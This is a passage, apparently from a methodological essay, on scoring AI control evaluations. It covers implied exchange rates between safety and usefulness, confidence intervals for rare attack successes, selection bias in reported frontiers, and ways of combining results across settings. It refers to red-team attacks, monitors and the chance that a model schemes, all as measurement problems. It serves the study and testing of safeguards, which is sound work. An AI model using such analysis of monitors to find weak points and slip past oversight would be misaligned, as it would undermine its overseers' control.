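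### Exchange rates hidden in composite scores

Any formula that combines safety and usefulness implies a value of k, even if nobody has stated it. To find it for small changes, divide the effect of one more point of safety by the effect of one more point of usefulness. With u for usefulness and s for safety, three common formulas give these results:

| Score | Implied k | At P (0.9, 0.5) | At Q (0.6, 0.8) |
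|---|---|---|---|
| Average, (u + s)/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, u × s | u/s | 1.80 | 0.75 |
| Harmonic mean, 2us/(u + s) | (u/s)² | 3.24 | 0.56 |

The harmonic mean is popular because it is low whenever either score is low. Its implied k at a safety of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.6 is (0.6/0.9)² = 0.44, so a point of usefulness counts as much as 2.25 points of safety. At P, a point of safety counts as much as 3.24 points of usefulness. Someone who ranks P and Q by harmonic mean treats attacks as nearly six times as important, relative to the work, at P as at Q. Hand found the same inconsistency in the area under the ROC curve.

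Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, use a harmonic mean to compare ways of making language models refuse harmful requests. The mean combines percentage scores for safety, compliance with harmless requests, and accuracy on reasoning tests. They chose it so that a high score on one could not hide a low score on another. They state no exchange rate between the scores, and the rate implied by the mean varies by method. On the smallest model they tested, one point of reasoning counts as 0.71 points of safety for the rival method SafeChain and 1.56 points for their own method, IFPO.

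The hidden rates do not affect the ranking in this case, because replacing the harmonic mean with a plain average leaves all six methods in the same order on each of the three model sizes. On the smallest model, IFPO trails STAR-1-mix by 1.7 points in reasoning but leads by 15.8 in safety and 12.2 in compliance. If safety and compliance count equally, STAR-1-mix would rank higher only if a point of reasoning were worth more than 16 points of either. That figure is better evidence for IFPO than the harmonic mean, because readers can judge whether any plausible user would value reasoning that highly.

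Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, declare a cost and then vary it. They test defences for AI agents that use external tools, some of which behave normally in trial calls and turn harmful on the final one. The defence has to accept or reject that final call. Their score, GuardedJoint, is

max(0, 100 − (ρ + 0.5) × harmful calls accepted − 1.5 × harmless calls rejected)

Both rates are percentages, and ρ is the declared relative weight of accepting a harmful call. Yan and colleagues set ρ to 1.5, describe this as an assumption about deployment, and report both error rates alongside the score in their main results.

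Even a declared penalty ρ can differ from the exchange rate k. Dividing the two weights gives k = (ρ + 0.5)/1.5, which is 1.33 when ρ is 1.5. They differ because the score averages the two success rates, which errors already lower, and then subtracts the errors again. The score also has a floor of zero, so a defence that accepts every call and one that rejects every call both score zero, even if one is worse for the user.

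Yan and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 3, which corresponds to a k between 0.67 and 2.33, and they call the ranking stable. The best method stays first throughout, but two pairs of mid-ranked methods swap places at ρ = 3. Yan and colleagues also kept the alarm thresholds they had tuned for ρ = 1.5, so they revalued the same operating points, whereas a developer facing higher stakes would choose new ones.

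A more important reversal lies outside the range tested in the paper. On unfamiliar tools, the paper's defence accepts 2.4% of harmful calls and rejects 25.5% of harmless ones, for a score of 56.9. A much simpler text classifier accepts 0.3% and rejects 37.2%, for a score of 43.6. The classifier is 11.7 points less useful and 2.1 points safer, so it is the better choice when k exceeds 11.7/2.1 = 5.6, or ρ exceeds about 7.9. Readers can calculate these thresholds only because the paper gives the error rates.

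Whether a k of 1.33 is cautious depends on the base rate of harmful calls. If half of all calls were harmful, it would mean that accepting one harmful call was 1.33 times as bad as rejecting one harmless call. If one call in 1,000 were harmful, it would mean about 1,300 times as bad. A published k is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

### A precedent in speaker recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published both for years. Since 1996 it has run evaluations of systems that decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording. The plan from NIST (2024) scores them with a detection cost function:

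cost = C_miss × p × miss rate + C_false × (1 − p) × false alarm rate

C_miss and C_false are the penalties for a miss and a false alarm, and p is the base rate, the assumed chance that the person is speaking. In a control evaluation, a miss would be a successful attack, and a false alarm would be honest work lost because of the safeguards.

NIST divides this cost by the lowest cost possible without listening, which comes from always answering yes or always answering no. For the values it uses, the result is

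normalised cost = miss rate + β × false alarm rate, where β = (C_false/C_miss) × (1 − p)/p

A system that scores above 1 is worse than no system. β gives the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss, so it is the inverse of k. The table applies the published values to two invented systems. System 1 misses 10% of target speakers and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while System 2 misses 5% and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

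| Evaluation | C_miss | C_false | p | β | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 10 | 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2010, main test | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 1.10 | 5.05 |
| 2016 and 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1% | 99 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2016 and 2024 | 1 | 1 | 0.5% | 199 | 0.30 | 1.05 |

System 2 is slightly better under the oldest values and much worse under all the others. Researchers could anticipate this because NIST (2010) announced the new values in its evaluation plan. NIST also said it would report results under the old values, so that people could still compare them with earlier years. NIST (2016) set two base rates and averaged the two costs, as the 2024 plan also does. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) lists updated cost parameters among that year's changes, so NIST had apparently used other values between 2016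 and 2024.

Publishing the values in advance keeps anyone from choosing them to suit the results and lets each team set its threshold to suit them. NIST scores the decisions at the announced threshold and also calculates the lowest cost that any threshold would have achieved, which distinguishes a poor system from a good one with a badly set threshold. A control evaluation could likewise announce k beforehand and have each blue team choose its operating point accordingly.

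The 2010 plan also stresses that its base rate is not the share of target speakers in the test recordings. Control evaluations need to make the same distinction.

Some evaluators in the field still prefer a measure that doesn't weight errors by their seriousness. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan* for a 2026 challenge ranks systems by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate, and uses detection cost as a secondary measure. Equal error rate needs no assumptions about stakes, but few users would choose that threshold when targets are rare. With a base rate of 1% and both error rates at 5%, a system raises about five false alarms for every target it detects.

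### When q and H are unknown

NIST can treat its base rate as a convention, but a developer who uses net value to decide whether to run a model needs roughly correct values for q and H. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a given model will attack, and the harm could range from a leaked file to a catastrophe. Multiplying two guesses gives a dollar figure that looks much more precise than it is. Someone who wants P to have the higher net value can also assume a low q.

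Choosing between measures requires only k, and often a rough estimate is enough. A team can publish the value of k at which the ranking flips (1 for P and Q, 5.6 for the two tool defences) without estimating q or H. Developers can then check whether their own estimates of k fall above or below it. The next table shows k and the best choice among P, Q and the trusted model alone.

| Chance of an attack | H is 25 × V | H is 125 × V | H is 500 × V |
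|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025: P | 0.125: P | 0.5: P |
| 1% | 0.25: P | 1.25: Q | 5: trusted model |
| 5% | 1.25: Q | 6.25: trusted model | 25: trusted model |

A developer who is confident that the chance of an attack is at most 0.1% can choose P even without knowing the harm to within a factor of 20. If the developer knows only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%, they cannot choose. Reporting the range shows that the choice is unresolved, which a single number would hide.

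In that situation, learning more about q may be worth more than a better safeguard. Suppose H is 125 times V, and q is equally likely to be 0.2% or 1.8%. At the average of 1%, Q is the best choice, with an expected net value of 0.35V. If the developer could find out which figure was right, it would use P at 0.2% (0.775V) and the trusted model alone at 1.8% (0.30V), for an average of 0.54V. The information is therefore worth 0.19V, while choosing Q over P without it gains only 0.075V. Redwood Research makes the same general point that better evidence about the likelihood of scheming lets a developer take precautions where they matter most.

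Ranges help less when H is a catastrophe. Even a tiny q can then push k far above 1.5, where the trusted model alone scores best under the formula whatever the safeguards achieve. A developer who believes that falling behind a reckless competitor could also end in catastrophe will set V enormously high too, which makes k a ratio of two very large and very uncertain numbers. The plausible range of k may then be wide enough to support any ranking, in which case a team can usefully publish only the safety and usefulness of each operating point and the values of k at which the best choice changes.

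## Judging whether a difference exceeds the sampling error

The value of k at which one control measure overtakes another is calculated from differences measured over a limited number of runs. For example, the two tool defences changed places at k = 11.7/2.1 = 5.6. If the safety gap of 2.1 points were uncertain by one point either way, that value could be anywhere from 3.8 to 10.6. Sampling error also affects rankings by dominance or by area.

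### Rare failures

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook interval for a rate p̂, observed in n runs, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. If no attack succeeds in 50 runs, p̂ is 0 and the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the team had proved that attacks never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval instead. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

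|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With no successful attacks, the largest such p is 1.96²/(n + 1.96²).

| Attack runs, none successful | Highest success rate in the Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 381 | 1.0% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 50 runs is therefore compatible with a safety of 0.93, and safety could be lower still against attacks that the red team did not try.

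The textbook formula also does poorly with more ordinary scores. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 results each, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the formula for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for evaluations with thousands. Control evaluations with 60 or 100 attack runs have far fewer. For the team that stopped 80 of 100 attacks and completed 170 of 200 tasks, the Wilson intervals are 71% to 87% for safety and 79% to 89% for usefulness.

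### Runs needed to detect a difference

Before running a comparison, a team can calculate how many runs it needs. If the two control measures have separate runs, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of runs per measure. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

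| True safety of the two measures | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|
| 80% and 62% | 96 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 99% and 97% | 765 |
| 99% and 98% | 2,315 |

In 765 runs, about 8 attacks would succeed against the 99% measure and 23 against the 97% one. In 100 runs, the expected numbers are 1 and 3, and about 22% of the time at least as many attacks would succeed against the safer measure as against the other.

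If two control measures have safety scores of 0.80 and 0.70 over 100 attack runs each, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 22. This interval includes both zero and 20 points, so the result is not evidence that the measures are equally safe. To show that a cheaper safeguard is about as good, a team has to set an acceptable difference in advance and check that the whole interval lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds beforehand. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. A control team could test its own analysis in the same way by running one control measure twice.

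### Shared tasks and repeated runs

Teams can often get a clearer answer from the same number of runs by testing both measures on the same tasks. For example, they could run the same attack against A and B on the same 100 tasks.

| | B stops the attack | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stops the attack | 66 | 14 |
| A fails | 4 | 16 |

A stops 80 attacks and B stops 70, as before, but now only the 18 tasks on which they disagree matter. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Bonett–Price interval for 15 to 100 paired yes-or-no results. This method adds one to the count of each kind of disagreement and two to the number of tasks. Here the interval for the difference runs from 1 to 18 percentage points, which excludes zero. The separate intervals for A (71% to 87%) and B (60% to 78%) still overlap, so readers cannot judge a difference by comparing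 error bars.

Pairing helps when the same tasks are hard for both measures. If every attack that beats the 99% measure also beats the 97% one, about 385 shared tasks are enough, instead of 765 runs for each measure. If the failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't help. Results from different settings can't be paired because they have no tasks in common. To pair results from two reports on the same tasks, readers need the result for each task or, as Miller suggests, the correlation between the two sets of scores.

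Running the same task several times causes the opposite problem, because the data look more informative than they are. Suppose a red team attacks 20 tasks ten times each and the safeguards stop 80% of the 200 attacks. If half of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is

√((0.08 + 0.08/10)/20) = 6.6 points

where 0.08 is half of the total variance, 0.8 × 0.2. The 95% interval is about ±13 points. Treating all 200 runs as independent would give ±5.5. Even unlimited runs on the same 20 tasks would leave ±12, whereas 200 different tasks with one run each would achieve ±5.5. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that grouping related questions tripled the standard error.

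A team can account for repeated runs by resampling tasks. It draws 20 tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all ten runs of each, and recalculates the difference between the two control measures. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Rewordings of the same attack also need to be kept together when resampling. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions instead of paraphrases. It cites Messing (2026), who found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

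Resampling by task avoids the worst mistake, but 20 tasks is still a small sample. Arawjo found that resampling intervals were too narrow in nearly all simulations with fewer than 100 items, and strongly advises against using them for samples that small. For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every sample size.

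The interval should include differences between tasks if the score is meant to describe more than the tasks tested. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. If only the 20 tasks matter, only the variation between runs counts, and the interval in the example narrows to ±4 points. A developer choosing safeguards for future work needs the ±13 interval, though neither interval accounts for a change of setting. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. For the wider population, it recommends considering mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These models often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions.

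None of these intervals accounts for the judge's mistakes. Suppose an AI judge rates safety at 85% on 500 attack runs. On another 50 randomly chosen runs, people rate it at 78% and the judge at 84%. Prediction-powered inference, which Arawjo recommends, subtracts the six-point difference from the original score to give 79%. If the judge was wrong on five of the 50 runs, the interval is about ±9 points, compared with ±3 for the uncorrected score and ±11 for the human labels alone. Even a judge that usually agrees with people needs this correction. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers commonly call "almost perfect".

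### Frontiers built from lucky results

A team that tests many operating points and reports the best will overstate its safety, because the best score is partly luck. Suppose 20 operating points are equally useful and each truly stops 80% of attacks. The team measures each on its own 100 runs, so every score has a standard error of 4 points. The expected best score is about

80% + κ × 4 points

where κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws κ is 1.87, so the best point looks like about 87%. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, warn that √(2 ln K), a common approximation to κ for K draws, is accurate only when K is large. It would put the best score here at 90%. An equally good rival with only one operating point would score 80% on average, and would seem to trail by seven points.

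The bias is smaller if the scores share errors, as they do when a team applies 20 thresholds to the same runs. If half of the error variance were common to all the points, the best score would be 85%. If the points differ in true safety, some of the best point's lead is real. If true safety had a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the best score would be about 91%, and the true safety of that point would be about 85%.

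Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

A frontier includes only points selected for their good measured results, so luck can affect every point on it. *Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) found in simulated experiments that repeated noisy measurements of one setting formed a cloud of points, and that the apparent frontier consisted of outliers from such clouds. At higher noise levels, frontiers that had looked reasonable did not reappear when the researchers remeasured the same settings. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) acknowledges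 that noisy data alone are not enough to calculate the true frontier of the tested points.

This optimism also inflates the area under the frontier. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization Under Uncertainties* (Trappler, 2026) explains why with an inequality. The best average area from points chosen before seeing the noise cannot exceed the average area from points chosen afterwards. Noise inflates the area when it affects which points are on the frontier. If the same points always stay on the frontier and the errors on the two axes are independent, the average measured area equals the true one.

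The remedy is to choose operating points on one half of the data and measure them on the other. In the example, the team would pick the best of the 20 points using 50 runs each, and the winner's score on its remaining 50 runs would average 80%. Using half the runs widens the interval from ±8 points to ±11, but the team can avoid this by running the winner again on fresh tasks if it has the resources. For a frontier, the team would use the first half of the tasks to decide which points to plot and the second half to calculate their coordinates. Some plotted points may then appear dominated, but removing them would again select points partly by chance.

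Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh items removed the average bias from reported gains, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, split the data many times and average the results, which makes the estimate less dependent on one lucky or unlucky split. Their estimate measures how well a team's rule for choosing among candidates works, rather than how good one particular winner is.

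### The most successful attack

Worst-case safety involves a similar choice, which biases it downward. Suppose a red team tests nine attacks on 100 runs each, and each attack has a true success rate of 20%. One will succeed unusually often by chance, so worst-case safety will look like about 74% instead of 80%. In the earlier example, safety fell because the red team found stronger attacks by trying more of them, whereas here all nine are equally strong.

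If the team picks the most successful attack on half of the data and measures safety against it on the other half, the score averages 80%. But when the attacks differ in strength, the team may pick one that is not the strongest, which makes the held-out score too high on average. The minimum score, which uses the same data to pick the attack and measure it, tends to be too low, so a team can report both. Neither accounts for attacks that nobody tried, which can only make true worst-case safety lower.

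A published frontier often involves both kinds of selection, since the team takes the worst attack at each operating point and then keeps the best points. Suppose again that every combination of operating point and attack has a true safety of 80% and its own 100 runs. With 20 operating points, the best worst-case score averages about 84% if the team tries two attacks and about 78% if it tries nine. Two teams with identical safeguards could therefore report scores about six points apart just because one tried more attacks, even if the extra attacks were no stronger.

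### A band around the whole frontier

If a curve has independent 95% intervals at ten points, the chance that the true curve passes through all of them is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, though readers often assume that it does. To make it 95%, each interval needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 99.5%, which widens a normal interval by about 43%. This is the Šidák correction, which Arawjo recommends for simultaneous intervals.

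Each operating point on a safety–usefulness plot has an interval on both axes, and the two intervals form a rectangle of plausible positions. Moving a point up or to the right never lowers the frontier, which is the highest safety available at each level of usefulness. If every rectangle contains its true point, the true frontier of those points therefore lies between two staircases, one drawn through the lower-left corners and the other through the upper-right corners. As long as the team includes every point it tested, even the dominated ones, this band also allows for points that looked best by chance.

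The control measure from the first example was tested at four points, each with 200 honest runs and 100 attack runs, so it needs eight intervals at 99.4% confidence. The band below uses Wilson intervals, with every run treated as a separate task.

| Usefulness required | Measured safety | Band for true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.89 |

The range in the second row is much wider because the point at (0.85, 0.80) may have a true usefulness slightly below 0.85. If so, it fails the requirement, and only the point with a measured safety of 0.60 remains. The rival T, at (0.90, 0.70), is well within the range that these data cannot resolve.

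Such a band is wider than necessary when operating points share runs, because their errors tend to be correlated. Zhang and colleagues calculate narrower bands for curves that show performance at different tuning budgets. They give each test item a random weight, apply the same weights across the whole curve, and record the curve's largest deviation. They repeat this many times and make the band wide enough to contain 95% of those largest deviations. A control team could do the same for detection rates at several audit budgets. To compare two monitors, it would calculate a band for the difference between their curves, using the same task weights for both. One monitor is reliably better at the budgets where this band excludes zero.

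Some plots that look like confidence bands show how much results vary from one run to another. *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (Watanabe, 2023) describes software that repeats a whole search, draws the frontiers reached by at least a quarter, half and three-quarters of the repetitions, and shades the area between the outer two. More repetitions locate those lines more precisely but do not bring them together, whereas a confidence band for the median frontier would keep narrowing.

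## Combining results from several settings

If two settings rank control measures in opposite orders, running more attacks won't show which measure is better overall. More attacks make the safety estimate for each setting more precise, but the team still needs a rule for combining the results, and the overall ranking can depend on which rule it chooses.

Suppose control measures A and B are equally useful in two settings, and sampling error is negligible. The figures below are invented failure rates (one minus safety).

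| Setting | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 10% |
| Email | 1% | 3% |

Five simple rules give these results:

| Rule | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.5% | 6.5% | B |
| Geometric mean | 4.5% | 5.5% | A |
| Worst setting | 20% | 10% | B |
| Mean ratio to B's failure rate | 1.17 | 1 | B |
| Mean ratio to A's failure rate | 1 | 1.75 | A |

### Means and worst cases

The arithmetic mean is the share of attacks that would succeed if the model attacked equally often in both settings. With 100 attacks in each setting, 21 of the 200 succeed against A and 13 against B. Although the settings have equal weight, coding decides the result, because B stops 10 more attacks than A there, while A stops only two more than B in email.

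Email should count for more if attacks on it are more common or more harmful. If a setting's weight is the number of attacks multiplied by the harm from each successful attack, A becomes the better choice once email has more than 10/2 = 5 times the weight of coding.

The worst-setting rule suits a developer who expects a hostile model to look for the weakest point. It ignores results from all other settings, so A's failure rate in email could rise from 1% to 19% without changing A's score. It also assumes that a successful attack does equal harm in every setting. If a successful attack on email did 10 times as much harm as one on coding, A's worst setting would still be coding (20 units of harm per 100 attacks), but B's would be email (30 units), so A would score better.

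The geometric mean of two failure rates is the square root of their product, so A's is √(0.20 × 0.01) = 4.5% and B's is √(0.10 × 0.03) = 5.5%. Cutting a failure rate from 2% to 1% lowers this mean by the same proportion as cutting it from 20% to 10%. A has the lower mean because its failure rate in email is a third of B's, which outweighs having twice B's rate in coding.

This makes the geometric mean very sensitive to rare failures. If A's 1% came from one successful attack in 100 runs, a second success would raise A's geometric mean to 6.3% and put B ahead. With no successes, A's geometric mean would be zero however often A failed in coding.

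Applying the geometric mean to safety instead of failure also reverses the order. A then scores √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89 and B scores √(0.90 × 0.97) = 0.93. The arithmetic mean ranks B first either way.

People who build composite indices often choose the geometric mean because it is harder to raise with one outstanding result. Caperna (2023), in *Aggregation methods*, explains that a strong component can fully make up for a weak one in an arithmetic mean, but only partly in a geometric mean. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, cite the Human Development Index as an example of the move to geometric means, and note that these penalise uneven scores. This also applies to safety scores, where higher is better, but a geometric mean of failure rates rewards uneven results because one very low rate can offset a high one.

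Averaging with full compensation, where high scores on some metrics offset low scores on others, can make a poor performer look better than it is. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on financial tasks and averaged nine metrics for each. The lowest-ranked model scored perfectly on efficiency and on avoiding repetition, apparently because it called so few tools. Those two metrics contributed more than half of its overall score of 0.412. Similarly, a setting in which attacks rarely work even without safeguards could raise a control measure's average score.

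### Ratios and the choice of baseline

Evaluators may divide failure rates by a baseline to allow for settings of different difficulty. For example, if measure A fails twice as often as measure B in coding and a third as often in email, A's mean ratio relative to B is 1.17. B's mean ratio relative to A is 1.75, because B fails half as often in coding and three times as often in email. Whichever measure is not the baseline therefore looks worse.

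Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that taking the arithmetic mean of normalised benchmark results leads to mistaken conclusions. This happens because the baseline changes the weights. Using B as the baseline means dividing coding failures by 10% and email failures by 3%, so an email failure counts 3.3 times as much as a coding failure. With A as the baseline, it counts 20 times as much. A wins only when an email failure counts more than five times as much as a coding failure, so it loses with B as the baseline and wins with A as the baseline.

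A neutral baseline has the same effect. Suppose that without safeguards, 80% of attacks succeed in coding and 5% in email. A then lets through an average of 23% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and B lets through 36%. A scores better because dividing by these success rates gives an email failure 16 times the weight of a coding failure.

Fleming and Wallace recommend the geometric mean instead. The geometric mean of A's ratios to B is √(2 × 1/3) = 0.82, and that of B's ratios to A is 1/0.82 = 1.22, so A ranks ahead with either baseline. In *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, Smith (1988) accepts that this result is consistent but calls it "consistently wrong".

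Smith reworks an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which two programs have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X takes 20 and 40 units of time to run them, and processor Y takes 10 and 80. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower, but the weighted geometric means of 26.4 and 23.0 make Y look faster. Smith argues that a summary should be proportional to the total time a user's work takes. Anyone who wants a ratio should combine the times first and then divide by the baseline.

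Averaging speeds instead of times can be just as misleading. In another of Smith's examples, one computer takes 1 second to run one program and 1,000 seconds to run another of equal size, while a second computer takes 20 seconds for each. The first computer's average speed is about 10 times the second's, although it takes 25 times as long to finish both programs. An evaluator who averaged the number of attacks per success across settings would make the same mistake. For A, that number is 5 in coding and 100 in email, a mean of 52.5. For B, it is 10 in coding and about 33 in email, a mean of 21.7. A would look more than twice as secure as B even though it lets more attacks through.

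For a control measure, the counterpart of total time is total expected harm, so the appropriate summary is an arithmetic mean of failure rates, weighted by the number of attacks and the harm from each success. If nobody knows those weights, one advantage of the geometric mean is that the order it gives does not depend on the units of measurement, which is theri­terion for a meaningful index in Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*. If each setting's failure rates were multiplied by its own unknown constant, every control measure's geometric mean would change by the same factor, and their order would stay the same. The order given by the arithmetic mean might change. For example, multiplying the email rates by six would give A a mean of 13% and B a mean of 14%.

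*Meaningful environmental indices* (Ebert and Welsch, 2004) works out which averages preserve rankings when the units of different kinds of data change. The geometric mean does so for quantities that have a true zero but no common unit, such as tonnes of one pollutant and litres of another, while the arithmetic mean needs a common unit. Failure rates have one, the share of attacks that succeed, but a successful attack in coding and one in email may do very different amounts of harm. The geometric mean gives the same ranking whatever those relative harms are, but it treats equal percentage changes as equally important, which may not match what the developer cares about.

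Averaging the area under the frontier has the same problem. Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, study decisions in which each party has its own frontier. They warn that the average area can improve even though one party ends up much worse off, and they propose a score based on multiplying the parties' results. In the earlier example, the largest possible area was 0.40 in software repair and 0.10 in report writing. A control measure with areas of 0.27 and 0.054 has a slightly higher average than one with 0.24 and 0.08 (0.162 against 0.160), but the second has the larger product because it achieves 80% of the possible area in report writing instead of 54%.

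### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Evaluators who distrust the scales can discard the scores and just rank the control measures in each setting. This can also go wrong, as the example shows if we add a measure C and a research setting.

| Setting | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20% | 10% | 15% | B, C, A |
| Email | 1% | 3% | 5% | A, B, C |
| Research | 6% | 8% | 4% | C, A, B |

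A beats B in two of the three settings, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so majority comparisons form a cycle.

Such cycles also occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and brevity on 57 exam subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. A search over different models and sets of three criteria found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

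The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. His theorem applies to two or more voters choosing among three or more options. If settings are the voters and control measures are the options, no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles, though ties are allowed.
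- If one measure beats another in every setting, it ranks higher overall.
- No single setting always dictates the overall order.
- The overall order of two measures depends only on how those two compare in each setting, and not on any other measure.

Majority voting violates the condition about cycles. The Borda count, which gives a measure one point for every rival it beats in each setting, violates the last condition. Suppose A beats B in three settings out of five, so A leads by 3 points to 2. If a new measure, D, ranks last in those three settings and between B and A in the other two, B leads A by 7 points to 6.

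| Points | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before D | 3 | 2 | – |
| After D | 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 | 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

B now leads, although no result for A or B has changed. D is worse than B in every setting, so nobody would use it, but B's developers could take first place by publishing it. Developers could also game such a ranking by tuning safeguards to a published setting. This would be similar to training a model on a benchmark's own data, which *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats as manipulation of the vote.

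Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use the scores themselves, such as the arithmetic mean. Those rules avoid it by assuming that scores mean the same thing in every setting, but evaluators tried ranks so that they would not have to assume this.

### Diversity and stability

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) measured how much these problems matter in practice. They examined seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine ranks. Their diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models alike and 1 if the rankings look random. Their sensitivity measure is the largest share of model pairs whose order an irrelevant change can reverse.

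For the rank-based benchmarks, the irrelevant change was adding models from outside the top 20%. For the averages, it was replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 among benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 among those that combine ranks. (Both figures include artificial benchmarks at the two extremes.) On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, irrelevant changes could reverse the order of 12% of model pairs. On OpenLLM, with a diversity of 0.82, they could reverse 54%. These are worst cases, since Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive noise and allowed it to replace nearly all of a task's answers. When at least half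 of the answers had to stay intact, the noise could still reverse 13% of OpenLLM's pairs.

Judges are a natural source of noise in control evaluations. If a judge recognises 80% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 20% of failed ones as successful, every gap between control measures in that setting shrinks to 60% of its true size. Averaging then gives the setting less influence just because its judge is worse. Evaluators need varied settings to learn whether safeguards work generally, but the more the settings disagree, the more the overall ranking depends on incidental factors such as judge quality.

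Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic. Across many combinations of models and criteria, majority comparisons gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. The rate fell to 80.8% when one accuracy criterion was combined with two efficiency criteria. They also prove that cycles cannot occur if the number of voters is odd and the options can be lined up so that each voter has one favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it.

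Operating points of a single control measure can meet this condition. If the frontier bulges outward and the points are ranked by net value in each setting, the loosest point ranks first when stakes are low and the strictest ranks first when stakes are high. The two extremes never both rank above the middle in the same setting. The majority choice is then the point ranked first in the setting with the median exchange rate, k. Control measures that use different kinds of safeguards may not meet the condition.

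If no consistent ranking exists, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one option still beats every other. If none does, an evaluator can report the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. For A, B and C, that group contains all three.

*A Novel Pareto-optimal Ranking Method for Comparing Multi-objective Optimization Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2024) uses dominance instead of votes. Applied to settings, the method would put every measure that no other dominates on the top level, remove those measures, and repeat the process for the next level. A and B would share the top level, and adding D would not change that. The method still violates Arrow's last condition, because a new measure that dominated A but not B would push A down a level. With many settings, most measures would probably share the top level.

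### Estimating the spread between settings

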